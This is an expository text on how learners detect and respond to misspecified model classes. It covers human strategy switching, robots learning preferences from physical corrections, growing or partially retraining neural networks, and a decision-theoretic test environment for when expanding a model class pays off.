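In 2012, Anne Collins and Etienne Koechlin proposed a model of human decisions that switches instead of averaging. In their experiments, people learned by trial and error which button to press for each of several digits. The feedback was occasionally misleading, and the correct rule changed without warning. In some sessions a few rules kept coming back, while in others every rule was new.

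In the model, a person monitors a small number of strategies and estimates how likely each is to fit the current situation, allowing for the possibility that none does. One of them controls behaviour. A strategy counts as reliable if this probability is above one half, so at most one can be reliable at a time. The rule is then:

1. If the current strategy is reliable, keep it and go on adjusting it.
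2. If another monitored strategy is reliable, switch to it.
3. If none is reliable, create a new strategy from a mixture of those in long-term memory, and try it out.

Suppose a person has three strategies with probabilities of 45, 30 and 15 per cent, with 10 per cent left for "none of these". The first is the most probable, but it is below one half, so the person creates a new strategy. The person keeps the new strategy if it becomes reliable and drops it if an older one becomes reliable first. A learner that averages, as the COIN model does, would keep using all three strategies, giving the first the most influence.

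Collins and Koechlin found that this model predicted people's choices better than the alternatives they tested, and that people seemed to monitor no more than three or four strategies. That limit is a reason to have a threshold, since someone who cannot track every possibility needs a quick way to recognise that none of the tracked ones is good enough. Neither their threshold nor the COIN model's prior accounts for whether another model would be useful enough to justify the resources it would use.

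The two sets of experiments do not directly contradict each other. A person can push with a force halfway between two learned forces but cannot press halfway between two buttons, so switching looks more natural in the button task. The models differ more in their predictions for an uncertain person. In the threshold model, a drop in confidence from 51 to 49 per cent can start the search for a new strategy, whereas in the COIN model it would barely change the response.

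## A robot whose list of human preferences is incomplete

In Collins and Koechlin's model, a person who finds none of their strategies reliable creates a new one. A robot that cannot explain what a person wants can take the more cautious option of not learning from that person's behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this option in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), using a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table.

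The robot ranks paths by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, such as distance from the table, closeness to a laptop and speed of movement. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push would change the path's features and adjusts the weights to favour that change.

The weights are the parameters, and the model class contains every weighting of the listed features. If the person wants the cup upright and the list does not include the cup's angle, the class is misspecified. A push that straightens the cup usually also moves the arm slightly closer to or further from the table. With ordinary updating, the robot learns a preference about distance from the table, which the person did not mean to teach and then has to correct.

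### A confidence parameter for human input

The robot needs a model of how people behave, because nobody demonstrates a task perfectly. A common choice is the noisily rational person, who usually picks low-cost paths but sometimes picks worse ones:

$$P(\text{path } x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(x')}}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the list of features of path $x$, $\theta$ is the list of their weights, and the sum is over all possible paths. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the path with the lowest weighted sum of features. Doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities, so the robot keeps the length of $\theta$ fixed.

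Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and interpret it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did.

Suppose there are ten possible paths. Under one setting of the weights, the demonstrated path has a cost of 0 and the other nine have a cost of 1. The probability of the demonstration rises from 10 per cent at $\beta = 0$ to 69 per cent at $\beta = 3$, so the demonstration is evidence for a high $\beta$. Under another setting, five other paths have a cost of 0, and the demonstrated path and the remaining four have a cost of 1. The probability of the demonstration then falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent as $\beta$ rises from 0 to 3. If every setting gives a result like the second one, the demonstration is evidence against the whole class, and the most probable values of $\beta$ are low.

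A low $\beta$ also limits what the robot learns. At $\beta = 0$, every path has a probability of 10 per cent whatever the weights are, so the demonstration does not change the robot's beliefs about them.

### One correction in numbers

For full demonstrations, the robot can try many weightings offline. During a correction it has to respond almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on wasted effort. They assume that a person who wants to change a listed feature will push in roughly the easiest way that achieves the change. If $u$ is the actual push and $u^{*}$ is the smallest push with the same effect on the listed features, the estimate is

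$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^{*}\|^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. A large difference between the two pushes means that much of the effort had no purpose the robot can identify.

The robot then converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the correction. It does this using earlier pushes, for which the researchers had told people what to correct and so knew whether the robot's list included it. The update is approximately

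$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Ordinary updating sets $p$ to 1. (In the full method, the multiplier also depends on the size of the change in the features.)

The numbers in this example are invented. The only listed feature is distance from the table, which falls by 1 for each unit of downward push. The push has two dimensions, $\lambda$ is 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. One person wants the cup lower and pushes mostly downwards. Another wants to straighten the cup and pushes mostly sideways but also slightly down. In the earlier data, the value of $\hat\beta$ for the first person's push was nine times as common among explained corrections as among unexplained ones, while the value for the second person's push was nine times as common among unexplained corrections.

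| | Lowering the cup | Straightening the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Push down | 1 | 1 |
| Push sideways | 0.5 | 3 |
| Squared effort | 1.25 | 10 |
| Least squared effort for the same drop | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence $\hat\beta$ | 4 | 0.11 |
| Probability that the list explains the push | 90% | 10% |
| Change in table weight, ordinary updating | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in table weight, using confidence | +0.45 | +0.05 |

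Ordinary updating learns the same thing from both people because both pushed the arm down by the same amount. After two attempts to straighten the cup, ordinary updating would have raised the table weight by 1, compared with 0.1 for the robot that uses confidence. Like the learning rate in SafeBayes, the multiplier limits the influence of the data, but the robot sets it separately for each correction.

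### Tests with people

In the first experiment, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. When they tried to avoid the laptop, a preference on the robot's list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference missing from the list, confidence was low for every weighting, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

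The method failed when people started from a different position. They still kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A misspecified class can therefore go undetected if a listed feature happens to vary with the missing one.

Another 12 people each made single corrections while the robot followed a fixed path. Bobu and colleagues then computed $\hat\beta$ for different feature lists. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected. Corrections to unlisted features still changed the listed ones appreciably, so a robot using ordinary updating would have learned from those corrections.

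The main user study also had 12 participants, and compared using a fixed confidence with estimating it. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the relevant feature was on the robot's list in one task and missing in the other. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path, and how much the weights varied during learning.

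When the feature was missing, estimating confidence significantly reduced both measures. When it was present, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, although a study of this size could have missed a small disadvantage to estimating confidence. Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated confidence, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. The researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the desired path, so the study did not test people correcting a robot according to their own wishes.

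### The price of declining to learn

A robot that declines to learn from one correction can still learn from later corrections that it can explain, so this response is narrower than stopping learning altogether. It protects the weights that are already right, which is how it helped in the user study. But the robot also ignores a real instruction. Its arm gives way while the person pushes, then returns to its planned path, and it will carry the cup at the wrong angle again next time.

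Low confidence does not show that a feature is missing, either. A clumsy person also wastes effort, and $\hat\beta$ depends only on the amount of wasted effort, not its direction. Suppose one person pushes 1 unit down and 3 to the left, then 1 down and 3 to the right. Another pushes 1 down and 3 to the left both times. All four pushes give a $\hat\beta$ of 0.11. The first person's sideways pushes cancel out but the second person's do not, which suggests that the second person wanted something the robot had missed. To detect this, the robot would have to store the pushes it did not learn from.

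Repeated demonstrations helped in one such case. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal path dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not tell what they wanted from a single demonstration, but it identified the table feature with reasonably high confidence from all 12 together. The robot's definition of a good path differed from people's, so their demonstrations were not necessarily clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

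A person may also neglect a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for such neglect by measuring how much each listed feature varies across several demonstrations. If the cup's angle hardly varies, the person was probably controlling it. If the distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else. The robot names the unclear feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

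In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned preferences by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance made the preferences worse by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot perform the task made them worse by 0.016. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not the detection method.

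Their sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths that differ in the unclear feature. In simulation, after five answers, this gave rewards 13 per cent higher than a standard way of choosing questions. Both methods assume that the list already contains every relevant feature, so they can find a badly taught preference but not a missing one.

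### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot revises its model class when confidence falls below a threshold. With this method, called FERL, the robot asks for feature traces rather than more demonstrations of the whole task. In a feature trace, a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away in several directions.

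A neural network learns the feature by comparing pairs of states. For two states $s$ and $s'$ on a trace, the model of the person's judgement is

$$P(s \text{ has more of the feature than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

where $\phi$ is the network's output. Training makes earlier states on each trace score higher than later ones. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 741 comparisons. Training also encourages all the starting points to have similar values, and likewise all the end points. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, and goes back to the correction it could not explain to update that weight.

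The researchers compared FERL with a neural network that learned preferences directly from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks with one missing feature each, FERL learned preferences closer to the true ones at every amount of data tested, even though its traces contained fewer states on average than the demonstrations. FERL learns what matters separately from how much it matters, whereas the network has to learn both from the same demonstrations.

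Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. With these features, FERL learned preferences more accurately than the comparison method did from expert demonstrations on the real robot, though FERL still used expert corrections to set the weights.

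Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach, so the study does not show whether people can identify and teach a feature they noticed only because the robot did something wrong. Some preferences, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach by moving the robot's arm. If a clumsy push caused the robot's low confidence, the robot would ask for traces of a feature that does not exist. If a trace takes about as much work as a correction, teaching a feature with ten traces is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten later corrections.

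*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that have not yet learned the task. People first teach the robot each feature separately, then demonstrate how to combine them.

### Moving the laptop, or mentioning it

A feature trace can still be ambiguous. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup beside the laptop and tried to teach a robot to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup. Neither FERL nor any of the newer models they tested could learn from such traces that the feature depended on the laptop.

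The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. This let one of their models, which describes the arm's position relative to each object, learn a feature close to the correct one. FERL still failed because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. It also had no input for whether a cup was open or closed, so it could not learn to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find moving objects a natural way to teach.

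Reward models, the networks that developers use to score a language model's answers according to human preferences, can also rely on the wrong cues. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces unstable scores to over-reliance on unstable features, which it detects with sparse autoencoders that break a network's internal activity into simpler components. Detecting an unstable feature that the model already uses is different from detecting that the model lacks a feature people care about.

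A person can identify a missing feature more directly with words than with a push. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover the complaint and, if they do not, proposes a new feature and writes code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that seems irrelevant. The robot still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

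Adding features is not always enough. In simulated navigation tests, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00, the best possible, when the robot needed only one new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. Removing features keeps the list short, but the list becomes incomplete again if the language model removes something the person cares about but did not mention.

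## Neural networks: tuning weights, choosing layers or adding units

A neural network builds its own features, so missing features are harder to spot than in a robot's feature list. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed curve, the activation function. The weights are the parameters. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a network with one layer of such units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, if the layer is large enough.

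Large networks come close to this in practice. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. If a shift is structural only when no member of the class fits the data, structural shifts would hardly ever occur for a large network.

But training does not search every setting of the weights. It starts from the current weights and takes small steps that reduce the error, until the data or the computing budget runs out. The functions it can reach in this way form the network's effective model class. (A language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.)

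The effective class can be much smaller than the full one. For example, the model $y = ax + b + c\max(0, x - k)$ is a straight line plus one unit that bends it at $x = k$. If $k$ is 10 and every input is below 5, the unit outputs zero on all the data. Small changes to $c$ or $k$ don't affect any of the predictions, so training leaves both unchanged. The full class includes lines with a bend anywhere, but from these weights training can reach only straight lines.

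### Splitting the desired change

*Growing Tiny Networks* (Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the current weights restrict the next training step. For each example, the standard training algorithm computes the change in a layer's output that would reduce the error fastest. Adjusting the weights can produce some of that change. The size of the remainder is the layer's lack of expressivity, or expressivity bottleneck.

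For a single layer, the split is a least-squares regression. Let each column of $B$ hold the layer's inputs for one example, and let the matching column of $V$ hold the desired changes in the layer's weighted sums. Changing the weights by $D$ changes those sums by $DB$. The best $D$ minimises $\|V - DB\|^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(V - DB)B^{T} = 0, \qquad D^{*} = VB^{T}(BB^{T})^{+}$$

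where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. The first equation means that the remainder $R = V - D^{*}B$ is uncorrelated with every input to the layer, so the squares add up:

$$\|V\|^2 = \|D^{*}B\|^2 + \|R\|^2$$

The fitted values of this regression are the reachable part of the desired change, and the residuals are the bottleneck.

Verbockhaven and colleagues give the example of a line $y = x$ fitted to four points on the curve $y = x + 2\sin x$. With squared error, the desired change at each point is twice the amount by which the line falls short.

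| Input | Prediction | Truth | Desired change | Reachable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| π/2 | 1.57 | 3.57 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| π | 3.14 | 3.14 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3π/2 | 4.71 | 2.71 | −4 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

The squares of the desired changes sum to 32. Refitting the line removes 12.8 of this and leaves 19.2, which no straight line can remove. If the true function had been another straight line, such as $y = 2x + 1$, the remainder would have been zero and retuning would have been enough.

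For a straight line, the split between error that retuning can remove and error that it can't holds however far the parameters move. In a deep network, the split holds only for small changes to the weights, because larger changes also alter the features that later layers receive. Further training may therefore reduce error that retuning currently seems unable to remove, even when that error is large.

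### Choosing units to supply the remainder

Adding the unit $\max(0, x - \pi/2)$ to the line removes the whole remainder, because a line with a bend at $\pi/2$ passes through all four points. A unit that only tilts the line adds nothing, since the existing slope can already do that. A rule that scored candidates against the whole desired change would rate the two units equally, because each could account for 12.8 of the original 32 on its own. A rule that scored them against the remainder would give the bend 19.2 and the tilt 0. GradMax, an earlier growth method, does not subtract the part of the change that the existing weights can reach, so it can add redundant units.

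To find good units in a larger network, Verbockhaven and colleagues assume a new unit's incoming weights are small, which makes its output roughly proportional to its weighted sum. The best new units then come from a singular value decomposition of the correlations between the remainder and the activity two layers back, after rescaling that activity so its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a fully connected layer, the $k$-th unit reduces the average squared remainder by the square of the $k$-th singular value, $\lambda_k^2$. An engineer can therefore compare the benefit of one more unit with the resources it requires before adding it.

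This shortcut fails on the four points because a unit with small incoming weights acts almost like a straight line, and the remainder is uncorrelated with every straight line. The calculation therefore finds no unit to add. Verbockhaven and colleagues acknowledge that their method can get stuck in this way, and suggest falling back on random units or a direct search.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Each network started as a thinned version of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and grew to full size during training. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly after further training. The ranges cover two speeds of growth.

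| Starting width | Their method | GradMax | Thin network, never grown | Full network from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 70.3–70.9 | 67.0–69.0 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| 1/64 | 68.7–69.5 | 57.0–58.4 | 63.4 | 72.8 |

When growth started from the thinnest network, GradMax ended with lower accuracy than the thin network that never grew, despite having many more units. The grown networks had the same final architecture as the full network, and so the same nominal class, but their accuracy ranged from 57 to 71 per cent. Extra units help only if training can make use of them. In a separate test without ordinary training, adding units by the new method raised accuracy to more than 17 per cent, while adding random units left it at about 1 per cent, the chance level.

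The experiment tested which units to add but not when to add them, because every network grew on a fixed schedule to a size chosen in advance. The bottleneck alone is a poor guide to timing because noise also contributes to it. If a layer with 10 inputs already predicts as well as possible and the errors on 100 examples are pure noise, about 90 per cent of the desired change will still be unreachable on average. Verbockhaven and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a version of their method reaches zero training error after adding at most one unit per example, but a network with zero training error has also memorised the noise. They suggest testing singular values for statistical significance but leave this to future work.

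Even without noise, a model can fit its data exactly and still predict new points badly. The bent line fits all four points, but at the next point in the sequence, $2\pi$, it predicts 2.3, while the true value is 6.3.

### A rule for when to grow

Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Expanding Neural Networks*, use the reachable part to decide when to grow as well as where. Their natural expansion score is the squared length of the reachable part, divided by the number of examples. In principle, a new unit raises the score only by making more of the desired change reachable, so a copy of an existing unit adds nothing. The network adds the best candidate it finds if two conditions hold:

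1. The score rises by more than a set proportion.
2. The score also rises by more than a set absolute amount.

In the four-point example, the bend raises the reachable part by 150 per cent, from 12.8 to 32. With the first threshold at 100 per cent, the network would add the bend immediately. After a pure parameter shift in a linear model, the whole desired change is already reachable, so adding a unit cannot raise the score and the network only retunes. The second condition matters near the end of training, when the score is so small that a trivial gain can double it.

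The rule also limits how much the network can grow in each round. With a relative threshold of 100 per cent, every addition at least doubles the score, which cannot exceed the squared length of the whole desired change. If the absolute threshold is more than a thousandth of that limit, the network can make fewer than 11 additions before it has to train again. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them does not change the network's existing predictions.

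On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks that started with 10 hidden units grew to between 50 and 60 and classified over 97 per cent of test images correctly. With very small training samples, they stayed at 10. Final size increased with sample size up to about 60 per cent of the data and then levelled off, which suggests that the rule adds units according to how much there is to learn. In a test closer to distribution shift, Mitchell and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs, and continued training it on 200 categories from a larger collection. Ordinary retraining reached 48.2 per cent accuracy. Allowing the network to grow raised that figure by a relative 3 to 4 per cent, or less than two percentage points.

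Another of their experiments shows that the score depends on the training procedure as well as the data. When they repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps, two layers grew and shrank in time with the cycle, although the task never changed. Growth in such a network therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the world has changed. Thresholds on the score also reflect little of the resources a larger network needs. *Self Expanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) modifies the score with a term that depends on how many parameters an expansion adds.

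### Retraining only the last layer

Often the network already has the features it needs but gives them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that had learned misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of training images. A network trained in the usual way does badly on the exceptions, such as a landbird in front of water.

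They kept every layer except the last, and fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. This amounts to a logistic regression on features the network had already learned. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for a robust method that trains the whole network. Across four benchmarks, two with images and two with text, accuracy on the worst group rose by 9 to 41 points. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, because the misleading cue helps on most examples.

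A network can have learned the features even when its predictions show no sign of them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It classified only 38 per cent of the worst group correctly, but 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Two of their experiments show the limits of the method. In the first, each training image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit always predicted the vehicle. A new last layer could not identify the vehicle well from the network's features, apparently because the digit was much easier to learn. In the second, they tried to make a network classify images by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflict, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21 to 34 per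 cent, while training a whole network on images without their normal textures gave 81 per cent.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading cues. Someone must also know which cue is misleading to put together the balanced data the method requires.

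### Which layers to retrain after a shift

The best layer to retrain depends on what has changed, and it is not always the last. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained one block of layers at a time on a small labelled sample from the new conditions. Retraining the first block worked best when the images had become blurred or noisy. A middle block was best when the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels had changed.

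The table gives percentage accuracy under two natural shifts, one between hospitals whose microscope images differ in lighting and preparation, and one to satellite images from new regions and years.

| Layers retrained | Hospital images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
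| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Retraining all the layers can produce every function that retraining one block can, so when retraining one block works better, the reason must be that data is scarce. When all the layers can change, training also fits chance patterns in the small sample and overwrites features that were still useful. The forecaster deciding whether to keep old Nile records faced a similar trade-off between bias and variance. As expected, the advantage of retraining only the first block on corrupted images shrank as the sample grew. Lee and colleagues note that retraining more layers is better when data is plentiful.

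The choice of layers matters even more without labels. In one test, a network adjusted itself continuously to corrupted photographs by making its predictions more confident and consistent. Its accuracy was 46.5 per cent with no adjustment. Adjusting all the layers reduced this to 1.8 per cent, while adjusting only the first block raised it to 49.0.

An engineer seldom knows in advance what kind of shift has occurred. Lee and colleagues tried automatically choosing which layers to retrain, for example by the size of their gradients relative to their weights. This did better than retraining everything but no better than choosing the best layers by hand. With enough labelled data to set some aside, the engineer can retrain each block in turn and compare the results.

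### Networks that stop learning

A network can also fail to learn a task that its architecture could handle easily. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two categories of photograph. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

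They found that many units had stopped responding to any input, that weights had grown large, and that the remaining units' outputs had become more alike. The bent line with $k = 10$ is a small example of the first problem. Its unit does nothing on the data, so the remainder on the four points is 19.2, the same as without the unit. A network whose units no longer work therefore has the same expressivity bottleneck as one with too few units. Adding a unit would fix either, but when the existing unit has stopped working, resetting $k$ would be enough and would not make the model larger.

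Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, follows this logic. At regular intervals it resets a small fraction of the least useful units to fresh random weights, and in their experiments this preserved the network's ability to learn over thousands of tasks. But Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity even without inactive units, and in 2024 that several separate mechanisms contribute, so fixing one may not be enough.

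Training a fresh network of the same size on the new data is a direct test for lost plasticity. If the fresh network does well where the old one failed, the architecture was adequate. If only a larger network does well, the old one was too small. The comparison needs plenty of data, because a fresh network lacks any useful features the old one had learned.

Forgetting is a different failure, in which a network learns the new task but overwrites what it learned for the old one. The system in Erden (2026), *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, avoids this by storing descriptions of shapes instead of using the usual adjustable weights. It adds a new description when none fits and refines an old one only by removing requirements, so anything that matched before still matches. With digits arriving one class at a time over 20 cycles, it classified 87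 per cent of new images correctly. It retained earlier classes about as well as a network that kept 80 old images for rehearsal. So far it works only on flat black-and-white shapes, and it is less accurate than ordinary networks trained on all the digits together, which easily exceed 97 per cent.

### Detecting a shift without knowing how to respond

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested whether recognising a shift helps a learner to adapt. A simulated two-legged walker, controlled from camera images, had learned to walk with a normal body. Zhao then made its torso three or five times as heavy. A simple detector distinguished the changed conditions from normal ones almost perfectly. (Given one example of each, it would rank them correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.)

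Most ways of using this information failed. Penalising risky plans did not help because it gave the controller no better action to take. Directly retraining the controller lowered its score with a normal body by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Adding a single correction for all conditions lowered that score by 410 points.

The most successful method left the original controller unchanged and trained a small additional network, called an expert, for each known shift. The expert adjusted the controller's actions only when the detector reported a shift. This raised scores with a heavy torso by 5 to 8 points and did not significantly change normal performance. The improvement is statistically clear, but the walker still performs very badly with a heavy torso. The original controller scored only about 26 in that test, compared with about 975 in a test that merely doubled the damping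 in the joints.

The gains depended on how the experts were trained. Zhao obtained them by comparing actions from clearly better and clearly worse stretches of walking. An earlier version with the same design gave no consistent improvement because its training compared actions whose results differed too little. When weaker motors caused the shift, the original scores varied so much between attempts that such comparisons were mostly noise. The expert trained on them lowered the average score by 17 points, though this result was only marginally significant.

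The detector also could not reliably distinguish one abnormal condition from another. Eight methods for telling familiar torso weights from new ones did little better than chance, so Zhao had to define the known shifts by hand. With a heavy torso, even choosing an expert at random gave competitive results. In these tests, identifying the exact shift may have mattered less than knowing when to keep the original controller.

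## The Structural Revision Environment: when a richer family is worth its price

The rules for growing a neural network take little account of what the larger network costs to run or how long anyone will use it. In a preprint, Li and colleagues include both factors in a small artificial task, the Structural Revision Environment. The learner knows the price of a richer model class and how many predictions remain. A computer can calculate the best decision exactly or almost exactly, so the researchers could measure how much a learner loses by revising too early or too late.

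### Four causes behind the same failures

In each round the environment picks one of 16 ordered positions. The learner states the probability that the position's label is 1 rather than 0, then sees the label and receives a log score in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A learner that gave the observed label a 92 per cent probability loses 0.08 nats, and one that gave it 8 per cent loses 2.5 nats.

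The current model class contains 16 threshold rules, which give label 0 to every position below a boundary and label 1 to the rest. The richer class adds 120 interval rules, which give label 1 only to positions between a lower and an upper boundary. Each episode normally lasts 40 rounds and has one of four causes, which the learner never sees. Noise flips 8 per cent of the labels whatever the cause.

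| Cause | Share of episodes | Law behind the labels | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40% | One threshold | None |
| Exception | 20% | A threshold with one or two positions reversed | Local repair |
| Drift | 15% | A threshold that moves once | Retuning |
| Missing structure | 25% | An interval | Class revision |

An interval from 4 to 14 looks like a threshold at 4 with exceptions at 15 and 16. To compare the causes fairly, Li and colleagues generated episodes in groups of four, one for each cause. The episodes in a group share queries and flipped labels and differ only in the law behind the labels.

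Before each prediction, the learner can keep its current predictor, patch a position, or expand. The current predictor already allows the threshold to move once. Patching is a local repair that predicts a position only from the labels seen there. Expanding is a class revision that switches to a predictor that considers every law the environment can produce. In the standard setting, the penalty is 0.5 nats for a patch and 4 nats for expanding.

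### Surprise, evidence and value

The surprise of a label is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave it. One flipped label can produce 2.5 nats of surprise even when the model class is right. Structural evidence is the logarithm of the class-level ratio, which compares the model class with the catch-all predictor. The value of expanding the class is the future log score it is expected to add, minus the penalty for expanding, compared with the best alternative.

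These three quantities can disagree. Suppose the learner has seen positions 1 to 14 once each, with the labels that a threshold at 4 predicts, and position 15 twice, both times with label 0 instead of the predicted 1. The catch-all predictor gives those two unexpected labels probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, while the threshold gives each only 0.08, which adds 4.1 nats of evidence against the thresholds. But the catch-all predictor gives each of the other 14 labels only 1/2, while the threshold gives each 0.92, which subtracts 8.5 nats. The total is −4.5, far below the +3 that a 5 per cent risk of false alarm requires. A Bayesian learner who knows how common intervals are would already assign an interval a probability of about 70 per cent. The catch-all predictor is slower here because it learns each position separately.

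Li and colleagues used a variant of the environment with 16 possible labels to separate how surprising an observation is from the value of revising the model in response. They compared three histories whose deviations had the same total size. The most surprising observation in any of them was a single large deviation that did not recur, and at every price the best response was to ignore it. A patch was best when a deviation recurred at one position, and expansion was best when the deviations fell on positions that shared a property, such as being even.

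### How sure the learner has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the richer class is needed, and let $H$ be the number of predictions left. If the richer class is needed, staying with the old one loses $\Delta$ nats per prediction. If it is not needed, the richer predictor loses $\delta$ per prediction, because it spreads some probability over rules that do not apply. Expansion costs $c$, once. Expanding now instead of never is therefore worthwhile when

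$$H\,[\,p\Delta - (1-p)\delta\,] > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c/H + \delta}{\Delta + \delta}$$

The price enters only as $c/H$, the cost per remaining prediction.

This example uses $\Delta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 4$. The value of $\Delta$ is roughly the average loss of a fixed threshold when an interval leaves out the top four positions, where a quarter of the queries fall and the loss averages about 2.05 nats. The costs in the table are in nats.

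| Predictions left | Cost of expanding needlessly, $c + H\delta$ | Cost of never expanding when needed, $H\Delta - c$ | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4.25 | −1.5 | Unreachable |

The required belief is the loss from a needless expansion divided by the sum of the losses from a needless expansion and a missed one. With 40 predictions left, a learner should expand once its belief that the old class is wrong reaches 30 per cent, even though seven in ten expansions at that belief would prove unnecessary. With fewer than 8 left, it should keep the old class even if it is certain that the class is wrong, because too few predictions remain to recover the loss from expanding. When expansion is worthwhile, each round of delay loses $\Delta$, so a ten-round delay loses 5 nats, more than the expansion itself.

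Misjudging the horizon matters about as much as one good observation. The odds the learner needs rise twelvefold as the number of remaining predictions falls from 40 to 10. A correct label at a position where a threshold and an interval disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of 11.5 (0.92 divided by 0.08). But in simulations with several query schedules, such labels arrived in only 13 to 18 per cent of the rounds before expansion, so collecting one more could take six or seven rounds.

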